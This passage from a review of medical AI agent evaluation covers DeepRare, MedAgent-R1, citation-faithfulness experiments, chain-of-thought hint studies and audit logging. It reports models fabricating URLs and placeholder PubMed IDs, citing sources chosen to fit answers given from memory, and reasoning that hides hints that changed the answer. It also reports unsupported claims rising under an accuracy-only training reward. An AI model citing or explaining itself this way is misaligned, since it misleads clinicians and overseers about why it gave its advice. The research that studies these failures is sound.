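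Step 5 searches for references by disease name, so it will find genuine, respectable articles about almost any rare disease, whether or not the patient has it.

### Diagnostic results

Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare on seven public collections of cases, giving it only the patients' findings. Its average top-one recall, the share of cases in which the correct disease came first, was 57.18 percent. The best competing method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, reached 33.39 percent. All the models in the comparison are now well out of date.

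The average gives every collection equal weight, although the smallest has 40 cases and the largest has 2,283. Weighting by the number of cases gives about 44 percent. DeepRare did best on two collections of case reports that scientists or patients had uploaded (73 percent) and worst on discharge summaries from a Boston hospital (29 percent), which are closer to everyday practice.

Some of the gain comes from finding similar patients in the case bank. In the smallest collection, GPT-4o ranked the right disease first in 2.5 percent of cases on its own and in 62.5 percent with access to the case bank. The developers also tested about 150 cases whose diseases were absent from the bank. DeepRare helped less there, ranking the right disease first in 37 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for the language model alone.

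In another test, five physicians with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases diagnosed 163 patients from a Shanghai hospital. They could use search engines but not AI tools. DeepRare put the right disease first in 64.4 percent of cases, compared with an average of 54.6 percent for the physicians. Both worked from a list of findings, so the physicians could not examine or question patients as they would in a clinic.

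Adding genetic sequencing results raised top-one recall from 39.9 to 69.1 percent among 168 patients at the Shanghai hospital, and from 33.3 to 63.6 percent at a children's hospital in Hunan.

### What the specialists rated

The developers drew 180 cases at random from DeepRare's results to check its references. Three physicians, from a group of ten senior specialists in rare diseases, reviewed each case. They saw the patient's information, DeepRare's diagnoses and the reference list. They rated a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to DeepRare's final diagnosis. The average score per case was 95.4 percent, and at least half of the cases had a perfect score.

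A reference can meet this standard even when the diagnosis is wrong. An Orphanet page on sarcoidosis is reliable, and it is relevant to a diagnosis of sarcoidosis even if the patient has something else. Judging by the published figures, reviewers seem to have applied the standard this way. In the public tests, the five suggested diagnoses did not include the right disease in about a third of cases. If the 180 cases were similar and the reviewers had rejected references to diseases the patient didn't have, the average score could not have been much above 67 percent. No case in the histogram scored below 0.65, so even the worst cases in the sample had mostly acceptable references.

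The abstract of the *Nature* version, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), describes the result as "95.4% agreement on its reasoning chains" and as confirmation that the chains are valid. But the study didn't ask reviewers whether each reasoning step was sound, whether a source supported the sentence that cited it, or whether they agreed with the diagnosis. Reviewers could approve a page about the right disease even if it didn't contain the cited claim. When GPT-4.1 checked HEG-TKG's citations, it classed nearly half as this kind of mismatch.

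Other work has repeated the stronger wording. The review *AI agents in clinical practice* reports 95.2 percent expert agreement on DeepRare's "validity and traceability" in 50 complex cases. These figures differ from those in the current paper. The review infers from this agreement that the reasoning of such agents may approach the validity of specialist review, but a rating of references is weak evidence for that.

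Zhao and colleagues found two kinds of faulty reference. When DeepRare had no real link to an article, it sometimes invented a plausible web address. Other references were irrelevant, which the researchers attribute to wrong diagnoses that led the model to cite sources "unrelated to the true disease". This explanation fits poorly with the rating question, which was about relevance to DeepRare's own diagnosis. Some reviewers may have applied a stricter standard than others.

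It is also unclear how closely the physicians read the sources. Each reviewed an average of 54 cases, and some of DeepRare's answers cite more than ten references. The reference list includes the model's own summary of each source, so a reviewer could rate a reference without opening its link. The physicians must have opened some links, since they found some that didn't work.

### Why 200 diagnoses failed

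For the failure analysis, the developers randomly selected 200 cases in which DeepRare's five suggestions did not include the right disease. Three specialists reviewed each case, and each case received one label.

| Main reason for the failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave findings the wrong weight | 82 | 41.0% |
| Chose a disease that closely mimics the right one | 77 | 38.5% |
| Chose a different disease with related causes | 31 | 15.5% |
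| Factual error in the reasoning | 5 | 2.5% |
| Error in linking evidence | 5 | 2.5% |

A check of facts and links alone would target only the last two groups. The specialists placed 10 of the 200 cases (5 percent) in these groups, based on the main problem in each case. Allowing for sampling error, the share among all such failures is probably between 3 and 9 percent.

Some diagnoses failed because another disease mimicked the correct one. One patient had a developmental disorder caused by changes in the *CTCF* gene, and DeepRare diagnosed Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which produces very similar facial features and delays. According to the commentary on the case, this was the most astute prediction possible from the findings, since only a genetic test could separate the two. Another patient, a newborn, had a dangerous build-up of ammonia in the blood. DeepRare named one inherited enzyme deficiency,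 but the cause was a different one. The record did not include a test for orotic acid in the urine, which often distinguishes the two. Checking references would not have supplied the missing result, so a doctor would have done better to ask which test could tell the candidates apart.

Errors in weighing findings are harder to excuse because the decisive clue was available. One patient's list of findings included the correct diagnosis, focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a scarring of the kidney's filters. DeepRare treated it as one symptom among many, and its top diagnosis was CREST syndrome, an autoimmune disease of connective tissue. Its five references were OMIM and Orphanet entries, each about one of the diseases it had proposed. A reviewer using the question from the reference study could have approved all five.

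**How far the 5 percent can be trusted.** Since each case has only one label, a case counted as misweighed may also contain errors that a check would find. In the kidney case, the reasoning cites Raynaud phenomenon (fingers that turn white in the cold) and telangiectasia (small widened blood vessels) among the evidence for CREST syndrome, but neither appears in the patient's findings. Comparing the reasoning with the chart would have exposed this, although the published commentary attributes the failure only to how the evidence was weighed.

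The references in the paper's main example of misweighing have even more obvious faults. The patient had fragile bones and low levels of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme in the blood, which together point to hypophosphatasia, an inherited bone disease. DeepRare gave more weight to a positive antibody test, a common and non-specific finding, and diagnosed an autoimmune disease. It cited four publications: a declaration on population policy, two studies of head and neck cancer, and one on the psychological effects of castration and oestrogen treatment. Their PubMed numbers are 12345678, 23456789, 34567890 and 1234567. These look like placeholders that happen to match real records, so they would pass a check that the records exist, but anyone who opened one would have seen that it was unrelated to the case.

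A check of facts and links would therefore have raised an alarm in more than 5 percent of the failures, perhaps many more, but fixing the flagged errors would not necessarily have corrected the diagnosis. Removing the four irrelevant papers would have left the hypophosphatasia patient with the same wrong diagnosis and no references. In the ammonia case, the text cites references up to number 15 but the list ends at 11, and one patient cited in support of the diagnosis had a third disease. Repairing those citations would not have produced the missing urine test. The 5 percent is best read as an estimate of how often a factual or linking error was the main reason for the failure.

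The sample contains only failures, so it can't show whether faulty references are more common in wrong answers than in right ones. The cases came from tests without genetic data, and sequencing would probably have resolved some of the mimics. The specialists presumably knew the correct diagnosis when they labelled a case, which would make missed clues look more obvious. The paper doesn't report how often the three specialists agreed, and the line between a mimic and a misweighed finding must sometimes have been a matter of opinion.

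### Rating support and accuracy separately

In *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers of a simpler system separate questions about support and accuracy. They built a graph of 19,671 edges from 142 publications on ready-made herbal medicines for children with flu. A language model interprets the question, software runs one of several prepared queries, and the model answers from the results. Many agents consult a graph in a similar way, although this isn't a multi-agent system.

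The same language model answered 80 questions with and without the graph. Three specialists in traditional Chinese paediatrics rated the answers in random order, without being told whether the model had used the graph. They scored each answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness, and judged whether it contained any factual statement that lacked enough evidence.

| | Without graph | With graph |
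|---|---|---|
| Answers with unsupported content | 11 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| Average accuracy (0 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.05 |
| Average completeness (0 to 5) | 2.42 | 3.11 |

The graph improved results on all three measures, but answers in which the specialists found nothing unsupported still averaged only about 3 out of 5 for accuracy. One likely reason is that the model was told to report insufficient evidence when the graph did not contain an answer. Such a reply contains no unsupported claims but doesn't answer the question.

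The comparison somewhat favours the graph, because twenty of the questions asked where the evidence came from, which a model without sources can hardly answer, and the reference answers came from the same publications as the graph. The specialists' judgements of support also don't show whether the herbal medicines work, since the evidence for that is only as good as the 142 publications.

### What raters can agree on

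Specialists seem to agree more readily on whether evidence is relevant than on whether a model has used it properly. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians judged the two separately. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), ranged for individual physicians from 0.64 to 0.81 on whether the evidence matched, and from 0.48 to 0.69 on whether the model had applied it correctly. These figures are imprecise because few answers met the matching criteria. Still, the question in the DeepRare review is closer to matching, which is easier to agree on, whereas DeepRare's most common failure, at 41 percent, was giving findings the wrong weight.

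The influence of the question reviewers are asked is even clearer in *CDTD-Agent*, a pilot study of a multi-agent system for diabetes care. Thirty senior clinicians rated eight aspects of each recommendation for one patient, without knowing whether it came from the system, one of three general language models or one of two physicians. The reliability of a single clinician's score, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.045 to 0.771 depending on the aspect. It was highest for whether the Western medical treatment was appropriate.

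Averaging several raters helps, but not equally for every question. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

*k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*).

With three raters, as in the DeepRare review, a reliability of 0.771 rises to 0.91, but one of 0.045 rises only to 0.12. Reliability can also be low because the recommendations were about equally good on that aspect, leaving raters little to distinguish. With six recommendations for one patient, it is hard to tell whether that happened here.

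When reviewers approve nearly every reference, they will often agree by chance. If two reviewers each accepted 95.4 percent of references and chose their rejections at random, they would still agree on about 91 percent of the references (0.954² + 0.046²), with a kappa of 0. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians who checked a model's labels for 80 health questions gave identical scores 83 to 87 percent of the time, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18 because nearly all the scores were favourable. For the DeepRare review, it would therefore be more useful to know whether the reviewers rejected the same references than how often they agreed.

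The rule for combining reviewers' ratings also affects the scores. Zhao and colleagues averaged the three reviewers' scores. In *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, three clinicians rated answers from several systems, and the researchers recalculated accuracy, counting an answer as correct only if all three accepted it. This lowered accuracy by 14.4 percentage points for a system that used only a graph, but by only 2.4 points for one that combined a graph with text. The ranking of the systems stayed the same.

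**Blinding.** As with HEG-TKG, visible source identifiers probably let the flu specialists recognise many of the graph's answers. The DeepRare review covered only one system, so its reviewers knew whose references they were rating. The developers could have mixed in references they knew to be wrong, for example from another patient's answer. The share of these that reviewers rejected would have shown how carefully they were checking and made the 95.4 percent much easier to interpret.

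Other studies have asked clinicians to rate the reasoning itself. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, four kidney specialists scored nine steps for each of nine cases, from 0 (incorrect) to 2 (correct). In *From Answers to Arguments* (2026), clinicians rated the conclusion separately from five other parts of the argument in 50 cases. Unlike a single score for the references, both designs can show when a sound conclusion has poor reasoning behind it, or when a poor conclusion follows sound reasoning.

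*Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) comes closest to reviewing an agent's whole decision. Two senior clinicians reviewed 40 runs turn by turn, seeing what the agent knew at each point and which tool it called next. They identified the first decisive failure in each run and noted any important action the agent had left out. The urine test in the ammonia case would be an example of such an omission. Their scores for overall quality agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.82, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. That figure doesn't show whether they also agreed on where each run went wrong.

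## Experiments on whether the cited evidence determined the answer

A language model can generate an answer from what it learned in training and then cite a retrieved passage that agrees with it, so a reader can't tell from the answer alone whether it came from the cited source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation and counts a citation as faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document.

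Post-rationalisation is a problem even when the claim is true. Correcting the source may leave the advice unchanged, as with the metformin edge. A model that looks for a passage to match its answer may also overlook one that contradicts it.

### Removing or altering one item

The basic test is to change the evidence and ask again. Write *A(q, E)* for the answer to question *q* with evidence *E*. The tester picks one item *e* and compares *A(q, E)* with

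*A(q, E without e)* or *A(q, E with e changed to e′)*,

keeping everything else the same.

Suppose the evidence for a patient with an eGFR of 25 includes a passage that says metformin is contraindicated below 30. If the tester deletes the passage and the answer changes, the passage mattered. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the passage, or it may have used it the first time and then answered from memory or another passage. Deletion gave Du and colleagues a clear result for decisive graph edges because the model could rarely answer those questions without the graph. Altering the passage is more informative. If the tester changes the 30 to 20, a model that relies on the passage should stop calling metformin contraindicated, while a model that relies on memory should give the same answer.

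Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this kind of test on general-knowledge questions. Their software found a number, often a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. It then replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the classifiable answers kept the original number and so came from the model's memory. The four larger models cited a source for 89 to 100 percent of these answers, about as often as for answers taken from the passages.

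The rates depend on how believable the false number is. The 14-billion-parameter model answered from memory instead of the passage in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers shifted dates by two to five years, and in 17.6 percent when they shifted them by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date might still have relied on the passage when the date was right, so a medical version of the test should use small, believable changes.

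The tester also has to change every copy of the fact. Abbas and colleagues at first left passage titles unchanged, which roughly doubled the measured rates because a model could read the true date in a title. In a system that searches a graph, guidelines and PubMed, the same threshold may appear in all three.

A model that can answer a question from memory may still take its answer from the cited passage. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce 220 of the answers without any passages, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model reported the passage's number, gave a different one from memory and objected that the source looked wrong. This response is more useful because a doctor would want to see the disagreement.

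Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checks did no better than chance at identifying answers the model gave from memory, and they conclude that such checks are inherently unable to detect the problem. Their experiment doesn't demonstrate this, although it is probably true in ordinary use, where a citation chosen to match the answer will pass. For the 7-billion-parameter model, none of the passages cited for the 35 remembered answers still contained the number in the answer, so a competent judge should have rejected all 35, but the checking models missed the contradiction.

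Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested what leads a model to cite one document over another. They asked a 7-billion-parameter model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. Citations moved in this way for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and for 3 percent on a set based on web pages. This shows that matching words can determine which document a model cites, but not that the model ignored the Ledger article the first time.

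Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. A medical agent trained in a similar way cited considerably less faithfully than it had before the training.

### MedAgent-R1: making the reward depend on support

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes an agent with three search tools, one each for about 12,000 clinical guidelines and drug labels, a knowledge graph of about 2.1 million entities from UMLS and DrugBank, and PubMed abstracts. The agent writes down what it needs to know, sends a query, reads the numbered result and repeats this up to eight times. It then writes an evidence summary, in which every claim should cite a result by number, and gives its answer.

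The agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers first trained it on 38,000 worked examples written by larger models and filtered for correct answers and supported claims. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the agent tried each practice question eight times and the training made high-scoring attempts more likely.

When the score rewarded only correct answers, average accuracy on four sets of medical questions rose from 69.6 to 74.6 percent. But on a sample of 800 questions, the share of claims with no citation, or with citations that didn't support them, rose from 16.5 to 31.8 percent. Chen and colleagues call this share the fabrication rate, although it includes true claims that lack a citation. The agent could often answer from memory, and the score didn't reward careful sourcing.

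Their remedy was a reward that withholds credit for a correct answer unless the claims are supported:

*R = r_acc × gate + 0.2 r_valid + 0.5 r_faith + 0.1 r_concise*

- ***r_acc*** is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- ***r_faith*** measures claim support, despite its name. For each claim, a separate small model estimates the probability that the claim follows from each result it cites, and the highest estimate counts. If every claim scores above 0.7, *r_faith* is the average. If even one claim falls short or has no citation, *r_faith* is −0.5.
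- **The gate** is 1 if *r_faith* is positive and 0 otherwise.
- ***r_valid*** is the share of searches that return something relevant to the query.
- ***r_concise*** is minus the number of searches divided by eight. It discourages the agent from piling up results until one of them happens to support a claim.

The table shows the score for an attempt with three relevant searches and three claims that have an average support of 0.9. It also shows how the score changes if the answer is wrong or if one claim loses its citation.

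| Attempt | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, every claim supported | 1 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.04 | 1.61 |
| Wrong answer, every claim supported | 0 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Correct answer, one claim without a citation | 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.04 | −0.09 |

The agent therefore receives a higher reward for a wrong answer with well-supported claims than for a correct answer with one uncited claim. The new reward did not lower accuracy, which was 75.1 percent, and the rate of uncited or unsupported claims fell to 4.7 percent.

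The researchers retrained the agent without parts of the reward to see which ones mattered. The rate was 12.8 percent without the gate and 28.5 percent without either the gate or *r_faith*. A 14-billion-parameter version followed the same pattern. Its rate rose from 15.2 percent to 30.5 percent with the accuracy-only reward and fell to 4.3 percent with the gated one. GPT-4o, a larger but now dated model, answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly with the same search tools, and 8.8 percent of its claims were uncited or unsupported.

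GPT-5.5 judged the claims in these tests. Two physicians examined 300 cited claims, half from the agent with the accuracy-only reward and half from the agent with the gated reward, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3 percent of them. Most disagreements were over small inferences, such as concluding that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose adjustment when the source only advises against the drug at an eGFR below 30. The physicians accepted 82 percent of such inferences, and GPT-5.5 accepted 68 percent.

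The physicians found 29.9 percent of claims unsupported for the first agent and 5.2 percent for the second, which confirms a large difference. The exact figures are harder to interpret because the sample included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected and left out uncited claims. There is no obvious reason for the figures to be so close to the overall rates of 31.8 and 4.7 percent. According to the paper, the physicians' figures should not be read as estimates for all claims.

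### A supported claim may still have had no influence

The physicians checked whether the sources supported the claims, and the reward applies the same test during training. An agent could pass the gate by choosing an answer from memory and then searching until it found support for each claim. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can enforce grounding in evidence but doesn't ensure that the evidence influenced the decision.

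A case in their paper suggests how this can happen. The patient is a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, an earlier heart attack and an eGFR of 72. Both agents recommend metformin with empagliflozin, a diabetes drug that also lowers the risk of death from heart disease. The agent with the accuracy-only reward searches once and supports one of its three claims. It also misreports a trial, stating that empagliflozin reduced major cardiovascular events by 38 percent. The drug reduced those events by 14 percent and cardiovascular deaths by 38 percent. The gated agent searches three times, reports the figure for deaths correctly and supports every claim.

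The second answer is much better for a doctor who reads the evidence. But the order of the steps suggests that the trial didn't determine the choice of drug. The first search returned a guideline that recommends adding a drug from either of two classes, without naming one. The agent's next query already included "empagliflozin", so it had apparently picked the drug from memory before it looked for the trial.

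Chen and colleagues ran one experiment on whether the search results influenced the answer. They replaced all the results with ones for unrelated questions, or with a notice that the search had found nothing.

| Training | Normal results | Unrelated results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Accuracy-only reward | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Gated reward | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

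When given unrelated results, the gated agent lost about 17 percentage points and the agent with the accuracy-only reward lost about 5. This is good evidence that the gated agent's answers depend more on what it retrieves. The size of the losses is less certain because the figures for normal results are identical to the full-test-set averages, while the other two columns cover only the sample of 800 questions.

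The experiment changed all the results at once, so it can't show which of them, if any, determined a particular answer. The gated agent also got 54.6 percent of the questions right with no results. Some of these were lucky guesses, but the agent must be able to answer many questions from either its sources or its memory.

### An experiment that could show influence

To show that a cited item determined an answer, a tester would have to change only that item and keep the other search results fixed, since an agent that is free to search again might find the original fact. In the diabetes case, the tester could rewrite the trial result to show that empagliflozin had no benefit for the heart. An agent that relied on the trial should then recommend another drug, or at least report that the evidence no longer favours empagliflozin. If its answer doesn't change, the trial probably wasn't the reason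 for it.

As controls, the tester should also alter a result the agent didn't cite, and run the unaltered case several times to see how often the answer changes by chance. Khan and Bhuyan's work shows how results can mislead without controls. In one version of their test, models cited the altered passage in 79 to 90 percent of cases, which would look alarming without a baseline. The figure was 100 percent without the alteration, because the researchers had chosen passages that the models already cited for another sentence.

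*EviScope* (2026) has a similar design for general questions. It asks each of 40 questions under four conditions: with sufficient evidence, with irrelevant passages added, with the supporting passage removed, and with conflicting evidence. A system that uses its sources should give the same answer in the first two conditions, decline to answer in the third, and react to the conflict in the fourth. The MedAgent-R1 paper reports no such test of individual citations.

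Researchers can test the patient's findings in the same way. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes removing one group of findings from a case and rescoring the same candidate diagnoses. Removing skin findings made the model favour the target diagnosis more in a hernia case and an influenza case, but less in a lupus case, where a rash is a clue to the diagnosis. Scores are more sensitive than final answers because a finding can raise a model's confidence without changing its first choice.

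An answer could pass such a test and still be wrong. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (*Faithfulness vs. Safety*, 2026) took 203 questions about clinical trials and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Nine models, most of them now well out of date, largely drew the same conclusions as they had from the real trials. When the treatment was replaced with "SIM card", one model reasoned that the term might refer to a flat, possibly absorbable material. Telling the models to be sceptical made them answer "uncertain" only slightly more often.

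The evidence strongly influenced the answers of the models that Mo and colleagues tested, but HEG-TKG's model resisted 12 of the 15 false statements in its evidence. The results may differ because Mo and colleagues changed the treatment's name everywhere, so nothing in the evidence contradicted the new name. The errors in HEG-TKG were isolated statements about diseases the model had already learned about in training. A hospital would want its system to follow a new guideline and resist a corrupted one, but a model that can check them only against what it learned in training may not be able to distinguish them.

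### Experiments on stated reasoning

An agent's log may also contain the reasoning that the agent wrote before answering. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether such reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

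Young repeated the test on 12 open models, which acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 percent of their displayed answers. A hospital that stores only the displayed answers would therefore lose most of these acknowledgements.

Tests with medical questions have given similar results. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered 86 to 92 percent of them correctly. When the prompt named a wrong option as the correct answer, they chose it 74 to 85 percent of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. The closest equivalent in a hospital might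 be a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter, although it would seldom be stated so directly.

Afolabi and colleagues also had the models quote the part of the question behind each step of their reasoning. When they blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again, the answer changed only about 10 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it may seem, because an exam case usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a doctor could lose one without changing the answer.

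Removing steps lowered overall accuracy by one to five percentage points, so it did more harm than good. The paper nevertheless states that the removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them. It compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, even though there were far more right answers to begin with.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in medical exam questions, such as the patient's age or the severity of the illness. For example, when they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", Llama 3.1 still reasoned about the acute form and answered with the same drug. In 72.9 percent of cases across 11 open models, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change.

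The unchanged answers themselves are mostly not a problem, because two clinicians who reviewed 197 of the edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them. Reasoning that omits the new detail, or even repeats the old one, is more worrying. Some of these omissions are probably harmless, since the reasoning need not mention a patient's age when it makes no difference. But Xu and colleagues also found that corrupting the written reasoning left accuracy about the same, and that models did no worse when they wrote none.

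Other experiments have found that a model's stated reasoning has more influence on its answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) reports tests of two medical models that interpret images. Editing a clinical detail in the stated reasoning changed 32.5 percent of previously correct answers in one model and 46.0 percent in the other. The effect was larger when the researchers inserted the edit into the model's own reasoning than when they presented it in a new prompt, and for one model the gap was 39.8 percentage points. A faithfulness figure therefore means little unless the testers describe how they made the edit.

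There is less public evidence about the newest models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), which covers documents on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4, concludes that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, using different methods. Medical researchers have also relied on changing a model's input or output text. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that traced a model's internal computations.

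### The use of an incomplete explanation

Reasoning that leaves out one influence may still describe others accurately. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava gave a model a hint, collected reasoning that didn't mention it, and then gave that reasoning back to the model without the hint. The model still became more likely to choose the hinted answer, so the written reasoning had carried part of the hint's influence and wasn't only a justification added afterwards.

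Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 explanations about 90 percent of the time. For hints in the formatting or metadata, sampling more explanations made little difference in the smaller models. This supports the argument for some kinds of influence but not for others. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the language model they used to detect mentions of the hint missed about two thirds of them, but the results held up when they kept only explanations that contained none of the hint's words.

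Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked a more practical question: does an explanation help an observer predict what the model will do next? In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Other language models then predicted its verdict on a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

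gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 78 percent with it, the gain would be 0.08 / 0.30, or about 27 percent. The gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and seven sets of questions, three of them medical. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about how it decides.

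A model's reasoning can be useful to a clinician even when it is incomplete. If the reasoning gives chronic kidney disease as the reason metformin is contraindicated, a pharmacist can spot the missing threshold whether or not that step produced the advice. Sound reasoning is less informative, because the model may still have left out something that influenced its advice. It can also mislead people about how the system will treat the next patient. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction.

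## Reconstruction of errors from the log

Changing one piece of evidence and asking the system again can also help explain a past mistake, if the hospital has kept enough data to restore the case. Suppose a pharmacist finds in December that in March a system wrongly told a patient with an eGFR of 38 to stop metformin. The graph may have held only the over-broad edge, the query may have missed a better one, an agent may have dropped a condition before passing the evidence on, or the model may have ignored the evidence. The displayed advice looks the same in all four cases, although each fault needs a different repair.

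### What the log must hold

| Item in the log | What the pharmacist can find out |
|---|---|
| Patient data as the system had them, with times and units | Whether the advice fitted what anyone knew at that moment |
| Exact queries, including those that returned nothing | Whether the system looked for advice on existing users |
| Retrieved items, including discarded ones | Whether the right evidence arrived and pruning removed it |
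| Every message between agents, with its sender and recipient | Where a condition disappeared |
| Versions of the model, instructions and graph, with the model's settings | Whether a second run tests the same system |
| Rules and thresholds applied | How a score or a finding became an action |
| What the clinician saw, did and gave as a reason | Whether the error reached the patient |

The log should hold the text of each retrieved item as well as its link, because a link to a drug label may later open a newer version. It should also record when each laboratory result reached the system. Otherwise, a creatinine result that arrived an hour after the advice can make a reasonable decision look careless.

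If the log shows only that a doctor overrode the advice, the hospital can't tell whether the doctor caught an error or had a reason specific to that patient.

### Why a second run may give a different answer

A complete log shows what happened, but an auditor who wants to know what would have happened with different evidence has to run the system again, and the agent may not repeat its decision even when nothing has changed. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. One different word in a query can bring back different edges, which can change the next query and eventually the advice. An auditor can set the software to always pick the most probable word, but a model on a provider's servers may still give varying output, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model since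 the original run.

An auditor can mistake variation between runs for the effect of a change to the graph. Suppose a system advises against metformin in 80 percent of runs on the same chart. Two runs with identical inputs will then disagree 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If an auditor deletes an edge, runs the system once and gets different advice, the deletion may not have caused the difference. Testing whether it did requires repeated runs with and without the edge.

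The agent's environment can also differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated working environment at 24 points, restored it, and continued each time with a fixed program in place of a language model. The environment's tools failed at random, and the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at a failure rate of 5 percent and in 20 at a rate of 20 percent. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed, although they had passed as identical. Once the researchers saved that position as well, every continuation matched.

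Five copies restored from the same save agreed with one another in all 24 cases, even where all five differed from the original run. An auditor who gets the same answer five times therefore has to compare it with the original log. The final score never changed in this experiment, so an auditor who checked only the score would have missed the differences.

A medical agent would face the same problem if a PubMed search timed out in March but worked in December. The auditor can avoid it by feeding the stored search results back to the agent instead of searching again. This works only until the agent sends a query that isn't in the log.

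### Decision2Care: probabilities in place of prose

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is much easier to re-examine because it writes no text. The agent, Decision2Care, was published in November 2026 and handles emergency and intensive care patients by choosing from lists and answering yes-or-no questions.

At each step, a decision model reads the patient's record so far and returns a probability for every option. A separate program applies fixed rules to these probabilities. It carries out the most probable action, such as a physical examination or a scan, and selects any laboratory test that the patient has at least a 0.5 probability of needing. The results go into the record for the next step. The log holds each question put to the model, the record the model used to answer it, the probabilities and the rule applied.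 An average case involves 233 questions.

One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after an operation to remove the gallbladder. From the history alone, the model gave a probability of 0.89 to cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder), although the gallbladder had been removed, and 0.05 to pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs). The probability of pulmonary embolism rose to 0.45 after an abdominal CT scan and to 0.96 after a chest CT, and the agent correctly diagnosed it. A reviewer can see the early mistake and the result that corrected it in the log.

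The program acted on the probabilities of the available actions, not on these disease probabilities, which the researchers obtained afterwards by putting extra questions to the model at each saved step. The log accurately records how the action probabilities became actions, but it does not explain why the model produced those probabilities. In that respect it is less complete than a rule engine's log.

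The log also records the steps of treatment decisions, so a pharmacist could trace how the agent arrived at an order. For a patient with appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, the agent first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone. An allergy check flagged ceftriaxone, so the agent replaced it with cefazolin. The check flagged that too, and the agent settled on metronidazole with ciprofloxacin.

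Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on 546 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, covering 12 diseases. They compared it with MIRA-v2 running on three language models. MIRA-v2 is an agent that writes out its reasoning and its requests for tests.

| System | Correct diagnoses | Median time | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
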